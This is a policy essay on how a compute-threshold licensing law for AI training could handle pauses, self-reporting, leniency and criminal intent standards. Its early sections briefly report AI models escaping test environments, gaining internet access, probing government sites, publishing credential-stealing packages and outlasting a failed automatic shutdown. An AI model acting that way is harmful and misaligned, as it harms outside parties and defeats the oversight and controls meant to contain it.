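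OpenAI has stopped frontier training for other reasons. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, described how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access (summarized in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that this was the company's second halt in three months and that it expected to "hit pause" again. A leading developer can evidently survive an 11-day pause, but this is weaker evidence about a small company or a pause whose length a government controls.

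Stopping a run quickly is technically possible. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system covers the answers that models generate during reinforcement learning, so it could interrupt that kind of training. The 35-second figure doesn't show how fast a company can stop initial training, which mostly processes existing data, but a legal deadline measured in hours should be easy to meet.

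An automatic stop still needs testing. In the September incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. Such a delay is alarming when a model is reaching outside its test environment. It would matter much less for an excess of compute, since the worked run would add under 0.1 percent of the threshold in that time. OpenAI also decided to start a fresh run rather than resume training that model. A developer whose only problem is the compute total could normally resume from its checkpoint.

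### Can the law make developers report themselves?

The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution lets people refuse to give testimony that could help convict them. Under strict liability, a developer who reports having passed 10^26 operations without a license admits every element of the model offense.

*Marchetti v. United States* (1968) shows how such a duty can fail. Federal law required professional gamblers to register and pay a tax. Nearly every state banned most gambling at the time, and officials made the lists of registered gamblers available to state prosecutors. The duty therefore applied almost entirely to people the authorities already suspected of crime, and the Supreme Court held that a gambler who claimed the privilege against self-incrimination could not be punished for failing to register.

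Three years later, in *California v. Byers* (1971), the Court voted five to four to uphold a law that required drivers in an accident to stop and give their names and addresses. Four justices reasoned that the law applied to all drivers and that most accidents involve no crime. Justice Harlan, who cast the deciding vote, thought that Byers did face a real risk of incriminating himself, but that the state's need for the information outweighed it.

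A duty that applied only to unlicensed developers above the threshold would be uncomfortably similar to the gambling law. Drafters could move it closer to *Byers* by requiring every developer of a large run, licensed or not, to report its running total at fixed points, starting at 5×10^25. Most of those reports would describe lawful training. But they would still disclose more than a name and address, so a court might side with an individual who objected.

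Few objectors would be individuals, however. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that the privilege does not protect corporations, partly because the state creates them and keeps a right to inspect how they use their powers. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it made even the sole shareholder of two companies hand over the companies' records, though prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had personally produced them. Nor can a company avoid answering by choosing a spokesperson who would invoke the privilege, because *United States v. Kordel* (1970) requires it to appoint someone who can answer without self-incrimination.

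An AI company would therefore have to report, but its head of training could refuse to sign if the report might help convict her. The narrow protection from the oil-spill law would remove much of her fear of being convicted. To compel her to speak anyway, the government would also have to give up using evidence derived from her statement. It would do better to put the duty on the company and let somebody else sign.

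Canada has allowed prosecutors to make more use of mandatory reports. In *R. v. Fitzpatrick* (1995), prosecutors charged a fishing boat captain with exceeding his quota, relying on catch reports that his license required. The Supreme Court of Canada admitted the reports, reasoning that he had chosen to enter a regulated industry whose quotas depend on honest reporting. This argument works well for a licensed AI developer that exceeds its limit, but is weaker for one that planned to stay below the threshold and never applied for a license.

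### Deadlines for the worked run

If the manager had asked for a new forecast on day 117, it would have shown a total of 1.01×10^26. The company would have had three days to notify the authority and could have kept training until just before the threshold. In the table's scenario, nobody updated the forecast, and an engineer noticed the excess six hours after the crossing.

| Time since the run began | Event or deadline |
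|---|---|
| 130 days | The total passes 10^26 |
| 6 hours later | An engineer sees a reading above the threshold |
| Within 4 hours of the reading | The company shows that the reading is wrong, or saves a checkpoint and pauses |
| Within 24 hours of the reading | It sends the authority a short notice with the total, the cause and the location of the model |
| Day 141 | The authority decides whether training may continue for now |
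| Day 145 | The company files a full written account |
| Day 221 | The authority grants or refuses a license |

The four-hour limit is looser than OpenAI's own rule for suspicious behavior by a model, because excess compute is less urgent and engineers may need to reconcile two measurements. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitors designed to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they must pause the run. If the company used the full four hours, the run would stop at about 1.003×10^26.

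A developer that forecast the crossing should not get those four hours, because it had days to prepare. When the authority's own guidance caused the mistake, the developer should still get the seven days that the reliance clause allows. During the pause, the developer should be free to test the model, since officials will want the results, but not to fine-tune it, release it or train other models on its outputs.

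If the authority misses the day 141 deadline, the run should stay paused. Permission by default would reward a developer for overwhelming a small agency with paperwork. The legislature could instead make the authority refund part of the license fee and let the company ask a court for a quick decision.

### If the authority refuses a license

The company should be able to return to its last checkpoint below the threshold. In the worked example, it would lose about ten hours of training. The miscalculating developer, which found out only after its run had ended, would lose ten and a half days of work that cost about $5 million. Developers often delete old checkpoints to save storage, so the law should require them to keep at least one from shortly before the threshold.

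Going back below the threshold would not undo the crossing, because otherwise a developer could train far past 10^26, study the result and then discard it without penalty. But refusing the developer a license shouldn't turn an innocent crossing into a crime, because guilt depends on what the developer knew during training. A license granted after the crossing should cover only later operations, or developers would have a reason to cross first and apply afterward.

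If no earlier checkpoint survives, the authority may have to order the developer to delete the model. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered deletion for other reasons. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos, alleging that the company had deceived users about the feature. Deletion can't be reversed, so until any appeal ends, the authority should hold an encrypted copy of the model that the developer can't run.

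## Whether leniency for prompt reporting works

A developer that finds it has run 1 percent over the threshold may doubt that anyone else will notice. A legal duty to report may not be enough to make it come forward, since reporting could lead to a prosecution that silence would probably avoid. Several American agencies offer leniency to violators that report themselves before officials discover the violation. None of these programs was designed for training compute, but some cover similar mistakes, such as shipping goods without an export license.

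### Existing programs

| Program | Who qualifies | Deadline | Benefit | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, most corporate crimes | Companies that report before prosecutors know, then cooperate and fix the problem | "Reasonably prompt" | No prosecution | Serious or widespread misconduct, repeat offenders, reports the law already required |
| Export controls | Companies that report before officials learn of the violation and open an inquiry | First notice as soon as possible, full account within 180 days | A lower penalty, often only a warning letter | None fixed; officials weigh aggravating factors |
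| Treasury sanctions | Companies that report before officials find the violation | Full account within a reasonable time | A starting penalty about half as large | Violations that another party had to report |
| Environmental audits | Companies that find, report and correct their own violations | 21 days | No penalty for seriousness, no recommendation to prosecute | Repeat violations, serious harm, breaches of orders |
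| Aviation safety reports | Pilots and others whose violation was inadvertent | 10 days | No fine or license suspension | Crimes, accidents, anyone with a violation in the past five years |
| Missed merger notices | Buyers that inadvertently failed to file | Promptly after discovery | Usually no penalty | Deliberate or repeated failures |

The Justice Department announced its current self-disclosure policy in March 2026 and applies it to every corporate crime except antitrust offenses. According to the department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, prosecutors will not charge a company that meets all the conditions, though it must give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. A company that cooperates and fixes the problem but narrowly misses the other conditions usually gets a non-prosecution agreement, with 50 to 75 percent off the lowest recommended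 fine. In other cases the discount can't exceed 50 percent, as the National Law Review's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026) explains.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) splits a civil penalty into an amount for the violation's seriousness, or "gravity", and an amount for what the violator gained by breaking the rule. A company that meets nine conditions doesn't pay the gravity amount, according to the EPA (2000). A company that meets all of them except finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program gets 75 percent off the gravity amount. The agency may collect the gain in either case.

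Neither program would work well for a developer that obeyed the reporting duty in a licensing law. The Justice Department generally gives no credit for reports made only to a regulator, under a clause quoted in Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The National Law Review notes that a report also doesn't count as voluntary if the company already had to make it. The EPA policy excludes violations that a company finds through legally required monitoring, according to EHS Daily Advisor. If the law required a running count of operations, a copy of that policy would exclude every threshold crossing the count revealed. A licensing law therefore needs its own leniency rule that expressly covers mandatory reports.

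Aviation's arrangement relies most on trust. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. A federal regulation bars the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from using the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but its policy is to waive the penalty if the pilot reported it within ten days.

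The protection covers only inadvertent violations. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), the Ninth Circuit denied it to an airline captain who had landed at the wrong Wyoming town. The court reasoned that someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who sets the cup on the edge of a table has made a choice, even without wanting it to fall. By that reasoning, a developer that plans a run of 9.9×10^25 operations with no automatic stop has also made a choice, even if it doesn't want to cross the licensing threshold.

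### How much a reporter should pay

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) is the standard economic analysis. Suppose the fine for unlicensed training is $100 million and officials catch half of all violators. A developer that keeps quiet faces an expected fine of $50 million. If the fine for those who report is $49 million, reporting is slightly cheaper, so the developer reports.

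The discount barely weakens deterrence. Before the run, the developer compares its gain from breaking the law with $49 million instead of $50 million. It would still go ahead with an illegal run worth $60 million and reject one worth $40 million. The state collects almost as much money on average, and it doesn't have to find the violators that report. Developers also benefit because they pay a known amount instead of risking a $100 million fine.

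How much detection work confessions save depends on how officials look for violations. After a chemical spill, a confession can end the search for the culprit. An unlicensed training run may cause no visible damage, so the authority has to audit developers without knowing which of them broke the rule. If it audits half of 40 developers and four confess, it still has to audit half of the other 36 so that violators who stay silent risk being caught. Its audits fall only from 20 to 18.

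A single reduced fine also won't persuade every developer to report. A company that owns its data center might put its chance of getting caught at 10 percent. If the full fine is $100 million, its expected fine is $10 million, so it won't pay $49 million to confess. The authority can lower the fine for developers that report, which weakens deterrence for everyone else, or improve its own detection.

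Waiving the whole penalty for developers that report themselves would be a mistake in most cases. A developer could break the law deliberately, report itself and keep the gain. Developers would also have less reason to avoid accidental violations. For a developer whose forecasts have a 10 percent spread, cutting the planned training run from 9×10^25 to 8×10^25 operations lowers the chance of crossing the licensing threshold by about 14 percentage points. If the expected penalty for each crossing is $50 million, the smaller run saves about $7 million on average. If reporting removes the penalty, the smaller run saves nothing, and the developer has less reason to give up the compute.

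The model deals with fines, but people convicted of the model offense could also go to prison. The executive who decides whether the company reports may be the person most at risk of prison, and a discount on the company's fine gives her little reason to report.

### Promises that companies can't enforce

A court will enforce a binding safe harbor against the government if the company has met its conditions. Under a discretionary promise, officials say how they expect to treat companies but keep the final decision. Export control uses a discretionary promise, the weaker of the two. Under the *Voluntary self-disclosure* rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), BIS decides how much weight to give a report and can still refer the case to prosecutors, and companies gain no enforceable rights. The rule also treats a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation as an aggravating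 factor.

Most reports to BIS have ended in a warning letter or no action, but the exceptions are hard to predict. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, describes three companies that reported themselves and still paid:

| Company | Value of the transactions | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% |
| Integra Technologies | $6.67 million | $3.3 million | 49% |
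| Exyte | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 54% |

Exyte's case involved low-sensitivity goods that local distributors had moved within China. The firm warns that if the government becomes more aggressive, companies may prefer to deal with violations internally.

This uncertainty can make reporting more expensive than silence. Suppose the reporting price is $49 million, but there is a 10 percent chance that officials will find fault with the report and demand the full $100 million. Reporting then costs $54.1 million on average, compared with an expected $50 million for silence. Without a binding rule to remove that uncertainty, the government would have to lower the reporting price to about $44 million to make reporting worthwhile again, or further if companies dislike risk.

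The Justice Department's policy is firmer than the export rule because under it prosecutors "will" decline a case that meets the conditions. Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, received the first such decision from the department's National Security Division. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two Bosch subsidiaries sent more than $70 million worth of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without the necessary U.S. licenses. Compliance staff had misapplied a complicated rule, and Bosch had missed several warnings from other companies. Bosch reported the problem before finishing its internal investigation, and in June 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute.

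Bosch still had to give up its $11.4 million profit, and it paid the Commerce Department a civil penalty of $36.2 million (Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*). Some of the money counted toward both, so the total was about $39.8 million, or three and a half times the profit. The declination letter does not protect individuals, and prosecutors can reopen the case if their assessment changes.

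It is hard to say how much leniency Bosch received, because the company maintained that its mistakes weren't willful, in which case it had committed no crime. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) points out that a company with a good-faith defense may not want to give it up for a reduced penalty, especially if prosecutors might never discover the conduct. The discount can also change. In May 2025 the department's Criminal Division promised a fixed 75 percent discount to companies that narrowly missed the conditions, and ten months later the new policy replaced that with the range of 50 to 75 percent.

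Even a signed leniency agreement can be expensive to enforce. Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company, obtained one in 2003 after reporting a cartel. The Justice Department withdrew the agreement the next year, alleging that the company had continued to take part in the cartel after discovering it, and later obtained an indictment. A judge dismissed the charges in 2007, after more than three years of litigation, because the company had kept its side of the agreement.

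### What studies of self-reporting have found

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the best-known study of environmental self-reporting, examined facilities that had reported their own violations to the EPA and promised to police themselves. Regulators shifted enforcement away from these facilities, which later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter treatment was deserved.

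The 2008 version of the study found a decline in abnormal events that caused toxic pollution. But when Toffel and Short separated facilities by their past records, they found strong evidence of improvement only at those with clean records. This matters for a licensing authority, which would most like to change the behavior of developers with poor records.

These results don't show that leniency caused the improvement. A new plant manager who takes compliance seriously might order an audit, report the violations and install better equipment. Her plant would look better than its neighbors even if the EPA had offered no leniency. Comparing a facility with its own past removes some differences between plants, but it can't remove the effect of a management change that led to both the report and the improvement. Also, if regulators inspect self-reporters less often, they will probably record fewer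 violations there, whether or not the facilities have improved. Data on pollution events are less affected by inspection frequency, so the 2008 result is useful despite its narrower scope.

Other research suggests that companies report more readily when they feel watched. "Coerced Confessions" (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement, or if a law gave them immunity for the violations they disclosed. The immunity finding gives some support to a binding safe harbor. Short's later work on hundreds of industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act found that watching companies does more than warning them to make them keep their promises (Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*).

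Making reporting easier may have little effect without such pressure. BIS introduced a fast track for minor violations in 2022 but had seen no material change in the number of reports by 2023, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*.

In "Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement" (2009), the economist Nathan Miller analyzed 20 years of U.S. antitrust cases against cartels. He estimated that a more generous leniency program introduced in 1993 raised the rate at which officials detected cartels by 62 percent and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59 percent. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so both estimates depend on his model of how cartels behave. Leniency would probably have a smaller effect on AI developers. Cartel members race to confess because only the first gets full protection, but a developer that crosses a threshold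 alone has no partner who might confess before it does. The nearest equivalent is an employee who might go to the authorities.

### How AI companies reported incidents in 2026

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) gives a little evidence about how AI laboratories themselves report incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and told the EU's AI Office. But it did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a software registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

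Three incidents at one company can't establish a pattern, and the legal duty was unclear. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", but its definition may exclude a cyberattack that causes no physical damage. OpenAI may have left out the Ruby incident because it read the duty narrowly. These incidents also harmed or involved outsiders who could have reported them. A company that crosses a compute threshold may be the only one that knows, so its willingness to report incidents that outsiders could reveal is weak evidence that it would report the crossing.

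The gaps in the record suggest that a duty should depend on facts a company can observe. LawAI criticizes a California category that requires a report only when a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", because a developer can't make that judgment with confidence. The total number of operations is a much clearer trigger. LawAI also suggested that Europe consider a safe harbor like aviation's, or a softer promise to treat companies that report every incident as acting in good faith. Under the EU's code of practice, a report already doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing. But the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may lead other companies to conclude that reporting leads to more questions.

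### Small confessions, repeated accidents and illegal gains

Companies might confess to small breaches to distract regulators from large ones. By 2018 the EPA was receiving about 545 reports a year through its online system, and more than half fell under emergency planning rules, which largely require companies to file information about their chemicals (Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018)). We can't tell from the count whether those companies were hiding worse violations or missed filings are simply common. But if regulators inspect self-reporters less, as Toffel and Short found, confessing to a minor breach could help a company hide a serious one. An AI authority should therefore audit developers that self-report as often as it audits others. It should also follow BIS, which recommends that a company reporting a significant violation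 review the previous five years and disclose whatever else it finds.

A developer could also claim one accident after another. Merger regulators have dealt with this problem under a similar rule, which requires buyers to notify the government and wait before acquiring shares above a set value. Berkshire Hathaway failed to file a notice, corrected the mistake in 2013 and paid no penalty. About six months later, it converted notes into shares of a building-materials company, exceeded the limit and again failed to file. It reported that failure within a month but had to pay $896,000.

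There is a statistical case for treating the second accident more harshly. A developer with a 1 percent chance of crossing the threshold on each run has about a 0.4 percent chance of crossing it at least twice in ten runs. If the chance on each run is 15 percent, the chance of crossing at least twice rises to 46 percent. Two accidents in a short time are therefore much more likely to come from thin margins than from bad luck.

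Finally, a developer might report promptly and still profit from the illegal run. The EPA and the Justice Department both try to recover what the violator gained, which is fairly easy when the gain is a saved expense or the profit on a shipment of sensors. But a model may earn nothing for months, and its main benefit could be a head start on competitors. The authority could reduce that benefit by borrowing from export rules, under which a company that has reported an unlawful export needs permission before it can use or service the item, and getting permission doesn't excuse the original violation. The authority could forbid use of the model until it grants a license, and add a delay equal to the time a normal review would have taken before the run. No penalty could remove what the engineers learned from the run.

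### A safe harbor for accidental crossings

A legislature could adopt the following rule:

1. The government may not prosecute a developer or its employees for crossing the threshold if nobody responsible for the run knew that it would cross or consciously disregarded a substantial risk that it would.
2. The developer must notify the authority within 24 hours after someone responsible for the run learns of the crossing, and before the authority tells the developer that it is investigating. The notice counts even though the law requires it.
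3. The developer must pause the run on time and not use the model without permission.
4. Within 15 days it must file a full account that covers all its runs above 5×10^25 operations in the past five years. The rule doesn't protect crossings that the account leaves out, and a knowingly false account ends all protection.
5. The developer and its affiliates can use the rule once every five years.
6. The developer must give up any profit from the model. It pays no civil fine if it met the published standard of care, and a quarter of the usual fine if it did not.
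7. A court must dismiss a charge that violates this rule before the case goes to trial.

The second paragraph uses an event that the developer can observe. Under the export rule, by contrast, a company can lose credit because an agency had already received a tip and begun an inquiry without telling the company. The 24-hour limit is strict, but it requires only a brief notice. The EPA originally allowed ten days for full disclosure, but extended the limit to 21 days because 53 of its first 274 reports were late (FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*). A developer that misses the AI deadline by a few days for a good reason should lose half of its discount but keep its protection from prosecution.

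Charging careless developers who report promptly a quarter of the fine relies on a guess about how many accidental crossings officials would otherwise find. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, that reduction is right if officials would find slightly more than a quarter of them. The authority could estimate the actual share from random audits and ask the legislature to adjust the reduced fine.

Under the four-tier schedule, the rule mainly removes the risk of a negligence charge, because a developer that satisfies the first paragraph can't be guilty of the knowing or willful offenses. The miscalculating developer would qualify if it reported within a day of finding the excess, though it would pay a quarter of the fine because it kept no running count. The defiant and unmeasuring developers would not qualify, but a judge could still shorten their sentences if they reported.

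The trading firm also falls outside the rule because it knew its total. If it learns about the licensing law a month after its run and confessing could bring up to three years in prison, it will probably say nothing. The merger agencies' approach would work better here. The firm would get one chance to file late, with a civil penalty at most, if it came forward promptly after learning of the law and had never applied for a license or received a warning.

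## Which standard deters best, and at what cost

A leniency rule affects developers that have already crossed the threshold. The mental state that prosecutors must prove can affect developers earlier, when they decide whether to train without a license, because it changes the chance that a violation leads to conviction. Economic models of crime can be used to compare the standards in dollars, though the results depend heavily on the inputs.

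### The fine each standard needs

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 article that began this line of research, assumed that people commit a crime when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this gives a simple condition. The company obeys the law if

*chance of punishment × penalty > gain from the crime*

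To punish a developer, officials have to detect the unlicensed run and prosecutors then have to prove their case. A mental-state requirement makes the case harder to prove.

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by training without a license, and officials detect half of all unlicensed runs. Suppose also that prosecutors can always prove the training, the total and the missing license, but can prove knowledge in only 40 percent of detected cases and willfulness in 20 percent. These figures are illustrative assumptions.

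| Standard | Chance of proof after detection | Overall chance of conviction | Fine that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100% | 50% | $100 million |
| Knowledge | 40% | 20% | $250 million |
| Willfulness | 20% | 10% | $500 million |

The chance of proving willfulness would vary between developers. The defiant developer's lawyers warned it in writing, so prosecutors might succeed in 80 percent of cases like that one, and a fine just over $125 million would be enough to deter such a developer.

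The chance of proof also depends on what records the law requires. If requiring developers to keep a running count raised the chance of proving knowledge from 40 to 80 percent, the fine needed to deter them would fall from $250 million to $125 million. The legislature would then get most of the deterrent advantage of strict liability without convicting developers who made honest mistakes.

### What strict liability costs an honest developer

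An honest developer planning a run of 9×10^25 operations has about a 15 percent chance of accidentally crossing the threshold if its forecasts have a 10 percent spread. Under strict liability, its expected penalty is $7.5 million (15 percent chance of crossing × 50 percent chance of detection × $100 million fine). Under a knowledge requirement, the expected penalty would be zero if juries never made mistakes. If juries wrongly convicted developers in a tenth of detected accidental crossings, it would be about $1.9 million, which is more than a tenth of the strict liability figure because the fine is larger.

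A fine only moves money from the developer to the state, so the $7.5 million isn't itself a loss to society. The loss comes from what the developer does to avoid the fine. Some precautions would be worthwhile, such as spending $500,000 on a good meter and an automatic stop. But the developer might also cut its plan to 8×10^25 operations, which would lower the expected penalty by about $7 million. At the rental prices assumed earlier, the compute it gives up would have cost about $5 million, so the threat of a fine more than doubles the price of that part of the run. A small company that can't improve its forecasts might stop training large models.

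Parker (2011), in *Developing Consensus Solutions to Overcriminalization Problems*, uses "over-deterrence" for rules that cost more to obey than the harm they prevent, and argues that the problem gets worse as the law weakens mental-state requirements. That was also the main point of his 1993 article "The Economics of Mens Rea", which argued that these requirements help prosecutors distinguish people who took care from people who didn't, so law-abiding people don't have to take excessive precautions. His argument has less force against a duty to measure, which costs little compared with a frontier run, than against a fine large enough to make developers stay well below the threshold.

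Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) helps explain why one fine can't suit both deliberate and accidental violations. They found that a company has less reason to be careful when it might escape punishment. But extra care also improves its chance of paying nothing, which can lead it to take more care than is worthwhile, especially if the fine is large or the company dislikes risk. They mainly studied vague legal standards, but noted that the same incentives arise when the standard is clear and the company only partly controls the outcome. A developer trying to stay below a compute threshold is in that position.

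Calfee and Craswell showed that a fixed fine should equal the *increase* in harm divided by the *increase* in the chance of punishment, rather than the harm divided by the chance of punishment, as economists had often recommended. If the honest developer plans 9×10^25 operations instead of 8×10^25, its chance of crossing the threshold and getting caught rises by about 7 percentage points. If we also assume that the larger plan adds $2 million to the expected harm to the public, the right fine is about $29 million. The $100 million fine needed to deter a deliberate violator is more than three times as large.

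A law with graded penalties can come close to both figures. Suppose every detected crossing brings a $30 million civil fine, and a developer pays another $175 million if prosecutors prove it acted knowingly. A deliberate violator then expects to pay $50 million, the same as under strict liability with a $100 million fine. The honest developer's expected penalty falls from $7.5 million to $2.25 million.

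### Developers that disagree about the chance of getting caught

Parameswaran (2021), in *An Economic Analysis of Criminal Intent and Willful Blindness*, gives a further reason to require a mental state. Suppose one developer thinks officials detect 10 percent of unlicensed runs and another thinks they detect 90 percent. Under strict liability with a $100 million fine, the first developer's expected fine is only $10 million, so it breaks the law for a $50 million gain. The second's expected fine for a violation is $90 million, so it may abandon a lawful plan that carries a small risk of becoming a violation. Raising the fine would deter the first developer but make the second even more likely to abandon lawful plans.

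Parameswaran proposes requiring recklessness, which in the model means going ahead despite believing that the act would do more harm than good on average. The state can then set a very high fine without discouraging worthwhile projects. However, the basic version of the model assumes that a court can see exactly what the defendant believed, so it leaves out the difficulty of proof that raised the necessary fine from $100 million to $250 million in the earlier example.

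The best standard also depends on the type of punishment. Parameswaran found that strict liability can be better when the penalty is a fine that benefits the public, such as by reducing the need for taxes. When punishment is costly to society, as prison is, the law should require more awareness than recklessness does. This supports strict liability for civil fines and a mental-state requirement for prison.

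### Reasons to learn the facts and the law

The standard also affects whether a developer finds out what the law requires. Louis Kaplow modeled this decision in 1990, treating legal information as costly but always accurate. Suppose somebody at the trading firm thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its run needs a license, and a lawyer would charge $50,000 to find out. Under strict liability with a $100 million fine, training without asking carries an expected penalty of $2.5 million, so the firm should pay the lawyer. Under a willfulness requirement, the firm risks no penalty by staying ignorant.

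Neither standard will make the firm check whether it needs a license if the question never occurs to anyone there. Sending chip renters the notice suggested earlier could therefore do more than raising the fine.

Hamdani, in *Mens Rea and the Cost of Ignorance* (2007), argues that strict liability is most useful for facts that a defendant loses almost nothing by ignoring. A developer already has a commercial reason to know roughly how much compute it will use, because it has to book and pay for the chips. The trading firm has no commercial reason to study AI licensing. Hamdani's argument therefore supports convicting developers that don't know the law more strongly than it supports convicting those that don't know their compute total. Counting rules are an exception, because a developer has no commercial reason to work out whether trial answers in reinforcement learning count toward a legal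 limit.

Parker worries about the opposite problem, that strict liability makes people spend too much on information. In Parameswaran's model, both can happen at once, with some people checking when it isn't worthwhile and others failing to check when it is. For frontier training, too little checking is probably the more serious problem, because legal advice is cheap and an unlicensed run could be dangerous.

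### How strict liability can discourage internal policing

A company's managers may not know that a team is training without a license. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) showed that strict liability can lead a company to monitor its employees less, even though it is meant to make the company monitor them more. Monitoring discourages employees from breaking the law, but it also produces evidence that helps officials catch the company when an employee breaks it anyway.

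Suppose a team at a company has a 10 percent chance each year of carrying out an unlicensed run, and officials would detect 30 percent of such runs. With a $100 million fine, the company's expected penalty is $3 million a year. A monitoring program cuts the chance of a violation to 8 percent, but its records raise the chance of detection to 50 percent. The expected penalty rises to $4 million, and the company also has to pay for the program. It would save money by not monitoring, even though monitoring prevents a fifth of the violations.

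A due-diligence defense solves this problem if courts accept the monitoring program as reasonable care, because the company then pays nothing for violations the program fails to prevent. A large penalty discount for companies that monitor and report would also work. In this example, the discount would have to bring the penalty below $75 million per detected violation before the company gained anything from monitoring, and lower still to cover the program's cost.

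Switching to a knowledge requirement wouldn't necessarily help, because the company would still have a reason not to look.

### When prison is necessary

A fine can't deter a company that can't pay it. Shavell (1985) explains in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* that penalties such as prison become useful when the fine needed for deterrence exceeds the offender's assets. The necessary fine is more likely to exceed those assets when the offender has a lot to gain or a good chance of escaping punishment.

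A mental-state requirement can cause this problem by raising the fine needed to deter a violation. For example, a startup with $150 million in assets might stand to gain the same $50 million by breaking the law. Under strict liability, a fine slightly above $100 million would deter the startup, and it could pay that much. If prosecutors had to prove knowledge and the chance of conviction were 20 percent, deterrence would require a fine above $250 million, but the startup could lose only its $150 million. Its expected penalty would be $30 million, less than its gain, so it would go ahead.

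Prison can deter the executive who makes the decision, even if the company is almost bankrupt. Courts would probably accept a maximum of about a year under strict liability, while the four-tier schedule allows three years for a knowing violation and ten for a willful one. Multiplying each maximum by the assumed chance of conviction gives 6 months under strict liability, about 7 for knowledge and 12 for willfulness. An executive who cared only about expected time in prison would therefore fear the willful offense most, although it would be the hardest to prove. But judges often impose less than the maximum, and people may care more about the chance of going to prison than the length of the sentence.

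Prison also costs society money, and society loses the prisoner's work. The threat of prison can't change the behavior of people who don't realize they are doing anything wrong. This was one of Shavell's reasons for requiring a mental state, according to Parameswaran.

### Evidence on certainty and severity

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of punishment deters a risk-neutral company as much as doubling the penalty. A government could therefore save money by employing very few inspectors and imposing enormous fines. But Becker cited two 1960s studies of seven serious crimes, including robbery and burglary, across American states. The chance of conviction usually affected crime more than the severity of the punishment did, which in Becker's model means that offenders like taking risks.

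Companies and executives may respond differently from robbers and burglars. Shavell (2003) points out in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* that a 20 percent chance of losing $1,000 deters a risk-averse person more than a 40 percent chance of losing $500. Executives with a lot to lose might likewise fear a small chance of a long sentence. The studies of robbery and burglary are therefore weak evidence about AI developers.

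Research on companies is more relevant, though it seldom compares certainty and severity directly. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds the next year, mostly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. Enforcement actions without a fine had no detectable effect. This suggests that visible enforcement deters violations, but only when it carries a real penalty.

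A 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues, *What Works?*, found the clearest reductions in corporate crime when agencies combined several measures. Khanna, in *Politics and Corporate Crime Legislation*, reports that earlier studies gave little reason to think corporate criminal liability deters much more than civil liability. That finding concerns penalties on companies, so it doesn't show that prison fails to deter individual executives.

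On this evidence, an AI authority should spend money on audits before it asks for larger fines. Raising the chance of detection from 50 to 80 percent would cut the fine needed to deter a knowing violation from $250 million to about $156 million. A small developer would be more likely to have the money to pay the lower fine. Regular audits could also convince other developers that the authority is likely to catch violations.

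### Where the models fail

The calculations assume that a legislature knows how much a developer would gain. Shavell warns that when fines are based on gains, an offender profits whenever a court underestimates the gain even slightly. If an unlicensed model turns out to be worth $5 billion instead of $50 million, a $100 million fine under strict liability is trivial. Fines based on expected harm are safer because they can exceed the gain by a wide margin, but the harm from a new model is also very hard to estimate.

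*Catastrophic harm* can exceed any fine a developer could pay. Suppose an unlicensed run has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and officials detect half of such runs. The expected harm is $100 million, so the fine would have to be $200 million to reflect it. A large company could pay that fine but could never pay for the catastrophe, so punishing the unlicensed run has an advantage over waiting for harm. But if the chance of catastrophe is one in 100, the fine would have to be $20 billion. Most developers couldn't pay that, so officials would have to prevent the run.

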